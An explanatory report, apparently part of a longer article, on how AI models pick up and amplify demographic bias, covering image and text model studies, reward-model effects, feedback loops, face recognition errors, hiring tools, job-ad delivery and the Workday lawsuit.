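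Co-occurrence predicts much of what a model learns in pretraining, but counts from the example answers do not predict the shift toward female characters. Gadhia and colleagues checked the 2.1 million examples used in the first stage and found that female words such as "she" were only 7.7% more common than male ones. Mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly associated with men, which should have pushed the model the other way. A small number of examples, such as stories about invented characters, might have an influence that these totals hide, but the study did not test this.

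## When models exaggerate the bias and feed it back

If women are 67% of the people cooking in a training dataset, a model that copied the data exactly would also associate cooking with women 67% of the time. Researchers call it bias amplification when a model's outputs are more skewed than the data it learned from. Those outputs can then enter the training data of later models or change what people believe.

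### Cooking in a 2017 image dataset

The classic example comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained a model on imSitu, a dataset of photographs labelled with the activity shown and the person doing it, and kept 212 activities that mostly involve people. For each activity, they calculated one gender's share:

share(cooking, women) = women cooking / (women cooking + men cooking)

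Amplification is calculated for whichever gender was in the majority in the training data. It is that gender's share in the model's predictions for new pictures minus its share in the training data. The new pictures came from the same source as the training data, so a model that labelled them correctly would score about zero.

Women were 67% of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84% in the model's predictions, an amplification of 17 percentage points. The abstract reports the same change as a disparity that grew from 33% to 68%. It looks twice as large there because those figures are the gap between the women's share and the men's.

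Cooking was an unusually strong case. The average amplification was 5 points, and only 46% of the activities showed any. It tended to be larger where the data were more lopsided, averaging 7 points for activities in which one gender's share was above 70%. For example, men were 88% of the people tuning something in the training data and 100% in the predictions. In a second dataset, where the model had to name the objects in a picture and the person's gender, the average was 3.6 points and about two thirds of the objects showed amplification.

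### Why picking the likeliest answer exaggerates a skew

Suppose 67% of the cooks in a model's training data were women, and the model must label the gender of the cook in 100 new pictures, 67 of women and 33 of men. If every cook is too blurred for the model to judge their gender, it can rely only on the 67% figure from training. If it must give its single most likely answer for each picture, it will answer "woman" all 100 times, so the share of cooks labeled as women will be 100% instead of 67%.

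Always answering "woman" is right 67% of the time. If the model instead answered "woman" at random in 67% of cases, it would preserve the original proportions but be right only 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). A developer who judges models only by accuracy would therefore prefer the one that exaggerates the bias.

In practice, some pictures are clear. If the cook is recognisable in half of them and the model labels those correctly, it will label 67% of the cooks in the clear half and 100% in the blurred half as women, or 83.5% overall. This is close to the 84% that Zhao and colleagues found, but only by coincidence, since they did not measure how many of their pictures were clear. Their model did have to guess a lot, though, and got both the activity and a person's or object's role in it right only 24% of the time.

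A model can avoid exaggerating the bias by sampling its answers according to their probabilities instead of always picking the most likely one. For example, if a language model gives "she" a probability of 80% after "The nurse said that", it will write "she" 80% of the time if it samples, but every time if it always picks the most likely word.

### Do image generators amplify bias?

Image generators start from random noise, and different noise produces different people, so they should behave more like a model that samples. But Stable Diffusion seemed to amplify gender bias considerably when Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared it with its training data in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*.

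They generated 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then took 500 training pictures per occupation whose captions mentioned it, and calculated:

amplification = |% women generated − 50| − |% women in training − 50|

Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 points. The average across all occupations and prompts was 12.6 points, excluding occupations where the majority gender changed between the training and generated pictures.

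However, the prompts didn't mention gender, whereas about 60% of the captions did. People also mention gender more often when it is unexpected, as in "male nurse". Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Of the pictures whose captions didn't state an engineer's gender, only 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated pictures, so the model did not amplify the bias by this comparison.

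Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for every occupation, using captions progressively closer to the prompts. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Training captions used in the comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the occupation | 12.6 |
| Captions that do not state gender | 8.7 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.8 |
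| Most similar captions that do not state gender | 4.4 |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.7 |
| The same, for captions that do not state gender | 2.1 |

Matching the captions to the prompts therefore removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The 0.7 in the fifth row is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of those captions specified which gender to draw, and the model almost always drew it. The 2.1 in the last row is a fairer measure, and it is still small.

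Some amplification remains unexplained. With the prompt "A portrait photo of a/an" followed by an occupation, the amplification fell only from 17.6 to 8.7 points. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect on the pictures. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

Although the finding changes the explanation for the skew, users still get skewed pictures. People often type short prompts that don't specify gender, and someone who asks for an engineer will get a woman only 10% of the time. The finding also means that a developer who only counted the women in all the training pictures of engineers would miss the problem. The developer would need to count them separately in pictures whose captions don't mention gender.

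### More data and the "criminal" label

Developers have generally trained newer models on larger datasets, which could strengthen or weaken the stereotypes the models learn. Researchers can test this with words about crime, which LAION-400M's captions associate with men and with several racial groups. Girrbach and colleagues checked 59 such words and found that all except "felony" were more associated with men in both the dataset and CLIP.

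Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, also looked at race. They compared open versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M with versions of the same design trained on the 2 billion pairs of LAION-2B-en. They tested the models on portraits of 597 people from the Chicago Face Database. The people in the portraits had stated their own race and gender, and all wore the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression.

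For each portrait, the model had to choose one of eight labels: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". The last seven came from OpenAI's test of the original CLIP. In that test, CLIP gave one of those seven labels to about 14% of images of Black people. The table shows the percentage of portraits labelled "criminal" by models trained on the smaller dataset, then by models trained on the larger one. ViT-L-14 has 428 million parameters and the other two designs have about 150 million.

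| Group | ViT-B-32 | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99 → 80 | 89 → 49 | 12 → 77 |
| Latino men | 98 → 51 | 84 → 38 | 2 → 71 |
| White men | 89 → 33 | 63 → 27 | 8 → 61 |
| Asian men | 89 → 10 | 42 → 10 | 0 → 29 |
| Black women | 81 → 8 | 44 → 33 | 21 → 41 |
| Latina women | 16 → 1 | 21 → 14 | 4 → 39 |
| White women | 9 → 1 | 13 → 21 | 2 → 23 |
| Asian women | 11 → 0 | 7 → 2 | 0 → 7 |

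With more data, the large model labelled far more people as criminals, including 77% of Black men and 71% of Latino men. The two smaller models labelled fewer, except for White women in ViT-B-16. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reported that the average "criminal" score for Black men rose from 0.22 to 0.65. It tested only one design, so it could not have shown that other designs label fewer people as criminals when trained on more data.

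Both results look different when the other labels are included. In the large model, a 65-point fall in "suspicious person" almost entirely offset the rise in "criminal" for Black men, so more data had mostly replaced one insult with another. Their share of "human being" labels rose by one point, while the share for white women fell by 56 points.

The improvements in the smaller models are also uneven. In ViT-B-32, the "criminal" label nearly disappeared for Black women, but "suspicious person" rose by 62 points. The gap between Black and White men in "criminal" labels grew from 10 to 46 points, because the rate fell much further for White men. ViT-B-16 improved more clearly. Its use of "human being" rose for every group, including by 31 points for Black men and 53 for White men.

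Such large swings are possible partly because of how CLIP chooses a label. The model measures the similarity between the picture and each label, then converts the similarities into probabilities:

P(label) = exp(100 × similarity to the label) / sum of the same quantity over all eight labels

A label whose similarity is 0.01 higher than another's becomes 2.7 times as probable. Birhane and colleagues warn that changing the labels, or the sentence that contains them, could easily reverse the results. An unsmiling portrait may also resemble a police photograph, which could be one reason the models often labelled White men "criminal" too.

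The experiment can't isolate the effect of dataset size because LAION used a looser filter for the larger dataset, and Birhane and colleagues could not control other aspects of training, such as how many times each model went through the data. The more consistent finding is that Black men were the group most often labelled as criminals in five of the six cases, and Black women in the sixth.

*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) examines a subtler prejudice, people's tendency to judge someone's character from their face. The larger a CLIP model's dataset, the more closely the pattern of its judgements resembled the human pattern. A larger dataset may therefore help a model learn prejudices that are too faint to pick up from a smaller one.

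### Bias from scoring models

A generator can also become more biased after pretraining. Developers use scoring models, often called reward models, to rate pictures, then use the scores to filter images, fine-tune a generator or pick the best of several outputs. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is one example, and others are trained on people's choices between generated pictures.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how the people in a generated picture change when the picture is adjusted to get a higher score. They left the generator unchanged and altered its starting random noise in many small steps, each meant to raise the picture's score. The prompts were ordinary, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". A separate classifier labeled the first and last pictures as sexual or not, and another program measured how much skin they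 showed.

PickScore, which was trained on the choices of anonymous web app users, had the largest effect. It raised the share of sexual pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men across three generators. The increase in exposed skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. The researchers counted a picture as sexual if a four-level classifier rated it above "neutral", so the 19 points may include some fairly mild pictures. But their examples also include nudity that the prompts gave no reason for.

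They also tested whether the scores changed a person's perceived race. They searched for noise that made a generator draw, say, an Asian woman when asked only for "a photo of a doctor", and then raised the score as before. With a scoring model called HPS, 89% of the people who had not looked White at the start looked White at the end. The figure was 76% with ImageReward, another scoring model, and 36% with CLIP. People who looked White at the start nearly always still did at the end.

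The researchers also ran the process in reverse, lowering the score, to check whether the starting noise was so unusual that any change to it would return the generator to its default doctor. People who weren't White kept their perceived race much more often in this test, which suggests that the scores themselves favour White faces. However, the researchers classified race using CLIP's embeddings, and HPS is itself a modified CLIP, so the process may have changed the embedding more than it changed what a person would see.

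Abdel Magid and colleagues found similar bias when they compared scores for sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. The scoring models HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest". For occupations, the scoring models tended to give higher scores to the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States. However, men scored higher than women in many occupations where most workers are women, while women did not score higher in occupations where most workers are men.

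The study does not establish where the scoring models learned these preferences. PickScore's users may have preferred sexualised women, or the preference may come from the pictures they chose between or from the CLIP model that PickScore's developers started with. The numbers apply only to one method of using the scores, on three fast generators, so fine-tuning or filtering with the same scores might have a weaker or stronger effect.

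### Feedback loops in simulations

If developers train new models on the outputs of old ones, a small amplification could compound. Suppose an image generator matches the proportions in its training data for half of its pictures of cooks and always draws a woman in the other half. If 67% of the cooks in its training data were women, 83.5% of the cooks it drew would be women. A second such model trained only on those pictures would draw 92% women, and a third trained only on the second's pictures would draw 96%.

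Adding real pictures limits the exaggeration. If real pictures make up half of each new training dataset, and 67% of them still show women, women's share of the training data levels off at 78% and their share of the outputs at 89%. With or without added real pictures, a generator that reproduced its data's proportions exactly would stay at 67%. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) uses mathematical bounds and experiments to reach the same general conclusion, that bias stays more stable when models closely reproduce the bias of their training data and when more of the data comes from people.

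In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) simulated such chains with actual models. In one set of experiments, each classifier learned from the previous one's labels. In another, each image generator learned from the previous generator's pictures, and a chain of classifiers learned from those pictures. They used two datasets of coloured digits, with colour standing in for a demographic group, and two datasets of faces, CelebA and FairFace.

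In the chain of generators trained on CelebA, the minority gender eventually disappeared from the pictures, but this was not the usual outcome. The generators trained on FairFace kept the groups balanced even as their pictures deteriorated badly, and the groups in one of the digit datasets also stayed roughly balanced. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which group will come to dominate.

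The simulations also used harsher conditions than ordinary model development. In the main experiments, each generation trained only on the output of the one before, and within five generations the pictures of faces were useless for training classifiers. Mixing in an equal amount of real data slowed the decline considerably.

A developer could easily miss the problem. In the first set of experiments, each classifier appeared almost 100% accurate and almost perfectly fair when Wyllie and colleagues compared it with labels from its predecessor. Its errors showed only when they compared it with the original data, which a developer may no longer have.

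*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models repeatedly trained on synthetic text based on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies. Differences between demographic groups grew well before the usual signs of deterioration appeared, even while the models were getting better at predicting text. The effect was strongest when each model trained on its own output. A developer who watches only for falling quality would therefore notice the bias late.

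### Experiments on people

Bias can also pass from a model to its users. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) report experiments with 1,401 participants. People who interacted with a biased AI system became more biased, and the effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with each other.

They give two reasons for the difference. AI systems tended to exaggerate the bias in the human judgements they learned from, and people responded differently to an AI's judgements than to another person's. Participants often didn't realise how much the system had influenced them, so asking users whether a chatbot has changed their views would probably underestimate the effect.

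Pictures can influence people even when no AI system makes a judgement. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had 450 people search for occupations on Google News or Google Images, then report which gender they associated with each one. Those who searched for images were more likely to give gender-biased answers, according to Scimex's *Online images aren't keeping up when it comes to addressing gender bias*. This is evidence that online pictures can strengthen a stereotype, but the experiment tested search results in general, not AI-generated pictures.

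### What researchers have observed on the web

Guilbeault and colleagues also compared over a million images from Google, Wikipedia and IMDb with billions of words of online text, covering about 3,500 social categories such as "nurse" and "banker". Gender bias was stronger in the images than in the text. This may be partly because a photograph nearly always shows a person's apparent gender, whereas a sentence about a banker can leave it out.

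Guilbeault's team published a second study, on age, in Nature in 2025. Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* reports that the team analysed nearly 1.4 million images from five platforms and found that women appeared younger than men across occupations and social roles. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found a similar pattern in LAION-5B, so the dataset seems to share the wider web's distortion.

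These studies measure the stereotypes already online, without separating out what AI has added. But AI-generated content does reach the sites that crawlers collect from. Wyllie and colleagues cite a case in which unrealistic AI pictures of baby peacocks came to dominate the image search results for real ones. Some developers also deliberately add synthetic text to their training data, as with Olmo 3.

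The evidence for each step of the loop comes from different studies. Laboratory experiments have shown that biased outputs can make people and later models more biased, and studies of the web have found stereotypes that a new model could learn. None of them followed a bias from a deployed model's outputs into a later crawl and then into a new model. To do that, researchers would need to know which pages in each crawl were written by a model, and compare models trained with and without those pages.

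## Discrimination in hiring, advertising and face recognition

Biased models can keep people from getting jobs when employers use them to choose whom to interview or platforms use them to decide who sees a job advert. They can also get people arrested when police use them to find suspects. Researchers have measured unequal results in all three uses. They know much less about the causes, because the companies that sell these systems rarely let outsiders see the training data, let alone change it and retrain the model.

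### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. They first examined IJB-A and Adience, two public collections of photographs that developers use as benchmarks. They labelled each person's skin on a six-point scale from dermatology, and counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker. Neither benchmark had many darker-skinned women, so they built a third from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. The table shows each group's share of the people in the benchmarks.

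| Benchmark | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Parliamentary portraits | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

A program could mislabel every darker-skinned woman in IJB-A and still label 95.6% of the people correctly. The three programs had the following error rates on the parliamentary portraits.

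| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs caused the errors, since the Rwandan and Senegalese portraits varied more in pose and lighting. The South African portraits were consistent and included both skin groups. Microsoft's program mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in those portraits and nobody from the other groups.

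The skewed datasets in the study were public benchmarks, and none of the three companies disclosed its training data. The study therefore doesn't prove that the companies trained their programs on unrepresentative faces, though people often cite it as proof, and an article in SSIR, the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes this as one of its findings. Face++ mislabelled only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, so dark skin alone can't explain its errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that its training data may have lacked certain facial features or ways of presenting gender. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it.

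The companies improved their programs quickly. When Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 2% for Microsoft, 4% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data, but it had also improved the classifier, so the effect of the new data alone is unclear.

### Retraining a classifier on more balanced faces

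Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, came closer to testing the cause. They audited five public face datasets and found that even the two most balanced, UTKFace and FairFace, had too few pictures of some combinations of age, race and gender. They combined these two with pictures from other collections to make a more balanced dataset, BalancedFace, and trained the same classifier design on each of the three datasets. The table shows the percentage of each group that the classifiers labelled correctly.

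| Group | Trained on UTKFace | Trained on FairFace | Trained on BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 83.0 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| White men | 80.1 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| Black women | 55.0 | 65.0 | 72.1 |
| Black men | 92.5 | 75.8 | 73.5 |
| East Asian women | 88.2 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| East Asian men | 70.1 | 68.2 | 74.1 |

The UTKFace classifier labelled 45% of Black women as men and 30% of East Asian men as women. The paper's abstract reports that the classifiers misclassified women more often than men, but among White and East Asian people they misclassified men more often. A test comparing only women and men overall could miss both problems, because the errors partly cancel out.

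Among women in the study's five racial groups, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy fell from 33 percentage points with UTKFace to 20 with FairFace and 9 with BalancedFace. The gap narrowed partly because accuracy fell for groups that had done well, such as East Asian women.

The experiment supports the idea that more balanced data can reduce this kind of error. However, Bahiru and colleagues split each dataset into training and test pictures and seem to have tested each classifier on pictures from its own dataset, so some of the differences could come from easier or harder test pictures. All three classifiers were also much less accurate than the commercial programs, perhaps because the team retrained only the final layers of a general-purpose image model.

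### False matches and wrongful arrests

Labelling a face as male or female is a different task from recognising whose face it is. A recognition program compares the embeddings of two faces and reports a match if they are similar enough. The error that matters most in policing is a false positive, in which the program matches the faces of two different people.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms in a 2019 study. Many produced false positives 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. When the algorithms searched a database for one face, African American women had the highest false positive rates.

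Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces. Patrick Grother, who led the study, called this an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might produce fairer results. But NIST did not investigate the cause, and these developers may have differed from others in more than their training data.

Even a very low error rate can produce false matches when a database is large. If a program wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers, searching ten million photographs for one suspect will produce about ten false matches. If the rate is ten times higher for the suspect's group, and the database contains only photographs of people in that group, the search will produce about a hundred.

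In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after a face recognition program matched a still from a shop's security video to an old driving licence photograph of him. Before the arrest, a security contractor who had seen only the video picked him out of a set of photographs. In 2023, the same police force wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face search returned an old photograph of her and the victim picked it out. Both are Black, as are most of the people in the publicly known US cases of wrongful arrest after a face recognition match.

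The police could have prevented both arrests even with a biased program. A face search finds people who look like the suspect, so a witness may well pick out the person it returns even if that person is innocent. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams prohibits arrests based only on a face-recognition result, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. Police decisions also affect who is at risk. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 US police departments which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be the subject of a face search. A program with the same error rate for every group would still falsely match more people from a group that police search for more often.

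Nobody has traced a particular wrongful arrest to a gap in a face recognition program's training data. The total number of wrongful arrests involving the technology is also unknown, because police do not always disclose that they used it.

### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known case of biased data in hiring is a tool that Amazon built to rank job applicants. According to INFORMS (2021), an association for operations research, Amazon discarded the tool after discovering that it penalised phrases such as "women's chess team" on applications for technical jobs. The model had learned from earlier hiring, and most people in those jobs were men.

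A shortage of women in the data would not always have this effect. Suppose a company's records contain 900 male applicants and 100 female ones, and it hired 10% of each. The word "women's" would then not help a model predict who was likely to be hired. If the company hired only 5% of the women, or if the model learned only from the résumés of people it had hired, the word would lower an applicant's score. Removing the applicant's gender from the data wouldn't help, because the model could infer it from words like this.

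Most of what is publicly known about the tool comes from a 2018 Reuters report based on interviews with people familiar with the project. Amazon didn't publish the model or its data, and said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case is good evidence that a model trained on past hiring data can penalise women, but there is no evidence that Amazon denied anyone a job because of the tool.

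### Why résumé studies find opposite biases

Researchers can test language models for hiring bias by changing the name on a résumé to suggest a different gender or race, keeping the rest the same, and comparing the results. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes how Wilson and Caliskan (2024) did this with open-source models that represent résumés and job descriptions as embeddings in the same space. A résumé ranks higher if its embedding is closer to the job description's.

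Wilson and Caliskan compared the groups in many separate tests, using three models and nine occupations. White-associated names had a statistically significant advantage in 85% of the tests of race. Men had a statistically significant advantage in 51.9% of the tests of gender, and women in 11.1%. Because every statistically significant advantage counts equally, however small, these percentages measure how consistent the bias was. They don't measure its size or the chance that an applicant will lose out.

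Several 2025 studies found that chatbots favoured women. In an experiment described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, An, Huang and colleagues asked five models to score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores than white men. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. All five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now more than two years old.

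David Rozado asked 22 language models to choose between two equally qualified candidates, one with a male name and one with a female name. The models chose the woman in 57% of cases. They were also more likely to choose whichever candidate came first in the prompt, a finding that Gainrep's *AI hiring favors women over equally qualified men, study finds* reports alongside the gender bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models favoured Black applicants over white ones, and women over men, when the prompt included realistic details about the company and told the model to be selective. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, which Legal Insurrection's *New Research* presented as bias against white men. (Karvonen and Marks also equalised the rates by editing the models' internal representations.)

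These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies tested different kinds of model on different tasks. Wilson and Caliskan tested models that compare embeddings, whereas chatbots write answers and go through post-training. Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training made Olmo 3 much more likely to write stories about women, and a similar effect could have shifted chatbots' hiring decisions. To test this, researchers would have to give the same hiring task to versions of one model from before and after each stage of post-training.

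In Karvonen and Marks' experiments, a short instruction not to discriminate worked with a simple prompt but failed once they added the company details. Developers who test a model only with simple prompts could therefore miss bias that appears when an employer uses it.

A slight bias can look trivial in a study where a model scores résumés one at a time, but serious in a study where it must choose between them. Suppose a model scores a woman's résumé at 80.1 and an identical one from a man at 80.0. An employer who interviews everyone above 75 will interview both, but a model that has to pick one may pick the woman every time.

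Names are an imperfect substitute for race and gender. Wilson and Caliskan found that how often a name appears in text affected the rankings, so part of what looks like racial bias may come from some names being more common in text. This would still harm people with less common names, but developers might need a different remedy. Bias can also appear without a name. In a small test, *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) found that one model was more likely to suggest a job as a janitor when the writer used African American Language.

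### Four million real applications

Experiments with invented résumés can't show what happens to real applicants, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers that used the screening company pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The classifier gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

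The researchers applied the "four-fifths rule" that US regulators use to look for discrimination:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the difference is also statistically significant. An earlier study by pymetrics' own researchers also found no problem in the combined data.

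Combined figures can hide discrimination in individual jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The first job's model recommends 30 Black and 50 white applicants, a ratio of 0.6. The second job's model recommends 70 Black and 60 white applicants. Together, the models recommend 100 Black and 110 white applicants, a ratio of 0.91, so the combined data pass even though the first model fails badly.

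US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each job this way and corrected for the large number of tests, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of jobs, on Asian applicants in 5.3% and on white applicants in 0.5%. The affected jobs drew many applicants, so they accounted for 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. The 26% and 15% are shares of applications, although Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) gives them as shares of applicants. It also reports that equal selection rates would have meant 40,000 more recommendations for Black and Asian applicants.

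The training data are a plausible cause of the racial disparities. If most of a company's current employees are white, and white people play some of the games differently on average, a classifier could learn to prefer their style of play. But pymetrics tries to remove such disparities from each model before using it, and the researchers told Stanford University that they don't know why some remain. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, so the pattern among the rest could be different. The rule also compares selection rates without measuring whether the rejected applicants would have been good at the job, or whether the games predict job performance.

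Part of the harm comes from many employers using the same screening company, pymetrics. Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were not recommended for any of them, a higher share than if the decisions had been independent. Forty-two of the models screened applicants for more than one employer, and pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad result could count against someone for most of a year. More representative training data would not solve this problem.

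### The lawsuit against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* could decide whether a company that sells screening software is liable for discrimination against people who apply for jobs with its customers. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of employers, because employers plausibly delegated some of their decisions to its software.

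In May 2025 the court let people aged 40 and over join a nationwide age discrimination claim (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). Workday then argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over a practice only because it has unequal effects, according to HR Dive. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law to continue, along with a claim that the software screens out disabled people through signs such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday calls the allegations false and denies that its tools make hiring decisions.

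More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which could cover millions of applicants. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also says that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not.

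This comparison is weak evidence for Workday, because most job applications fail whether or not an employer uses AI. It would be more useful to compare the difference in selection rates between groups with and without each feature. The plaintiffs' evidence is also incomplete, since Workday says their expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the disparities. The court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminated against anyone.

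### Who sees a job advert

Bias can also exclude people before they apply. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project, cites a 2015 study by Datta and colleagues as evidence that Google showed adverts for highly paid executive jobs to men five times as often as to women. The study used simulated users, and the adverts came from a career-coaching service. Datta and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google, the advertiser or competition from other advertisers was responsible.

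In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought job adverts on Facebook and chose the same target audience for each, so the advertiser's targeting could not explain differences in who saw them. In the most extreme cases, adverts for jobs in the timber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and adverts for jobs at taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black.

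The main reason is how the platform chooses adverts. Each time a user could see one, Facebook runs an auction in which an advert's value depends partly on the advertiser's bid and partly on a prediction of whether the user will respond:

value = bid × predicted probability of a response + a score for the advert's quality

The prediction comes from a model trained on what users did with earlier adverts. Suppose a timber company bids €10 per click on a job advert, and the model predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. If we ignore advert quality, the advert is worth €0.20 when shown to a man and €0.10 when shown to a woman. A shampoo advert worth €0.15 for both would win every auction to reach a woman and lose every auction to reach a man, so a twofold difference in predicted clicks can mean that no women see the job advert.

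Ali and colleagues also tested whether people's reactions to the adverts while they were running caused the skew. They used pictures so transparent that a computer could detect them but people couldn't. Facebook still delivered the adverts to different audiences depending on whether the picture was stereotypically male or female, so it must have been predicting who would be interested from the picture itself. This is strong evidence that the model caused part of the skew, but the researchers had no access to its training data, so the link to past clicks is an inference from how such systems work.

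Competition between advertisers can have a similar effect without any biased prediction. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran an advert for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral, but more men than women saw it. Women who saw it were at least as likely as men to click on it. The researchers attributed the gap to price, since other advertisers pay more to reach young women.

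Better data may not help with this kind of bias. If men do click on timber jobs more often, the click data are accurate, and a larger sample would teach the model the same thing. *How AI Fails Women* (Gender Equity Policy Institute, 2026) argues more generally that some systems need more representative data, while others need a change in what they predict. An advertising platform could also limit how far the audience for a job advert differs from the people the advertiser asked to reach.

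Equality bodies in Europe have held Meta, Facebook's owner, responsible for gender discrimination in how it shows job adverts. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled against the company in February 2025 over adverts shown to Dutch users, and France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in a decision published that November. Both cases followed tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which had not targeted its adverts at either gender. Neither body is a court, and their findings are not legally binding. Unequal delivery was enough for them to find discrimination, so they didn't need to establish how the model had learned the pattern.

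### The claim that 44% of AI systems are biased

*AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals* (UN News, June 2026) reported a warning from UN Women and cited a study of 133 AI systems, 44% of which showed gender bias. Three months earlier, Donzel's headline, *44% of AIs contain gender bias* (2026), had presented the figure as if it applied to AI in general.

The figure comes from the SSIR article by Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi of the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender and Leadership. They wrote that they had analysed "around 133 biased systems" dating from 1988 onwards, of which 59 showed gender bias and 34 showed both gender and racial bias. Every system was in the sample because somebody had already reported it as biased. The centre describes its public list of such cases, *Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, as examples of documented bias and invites readers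 to submit more.

The 44% is therefore the share of known cases of bias that involved gender. It can't be used to estimate how many AI systems are biased, because the sample includes only cases where bias was found. It also isn't a reliable guide to which kinds of bias are most common, because journalists and researchers may look for some kinds more than others.

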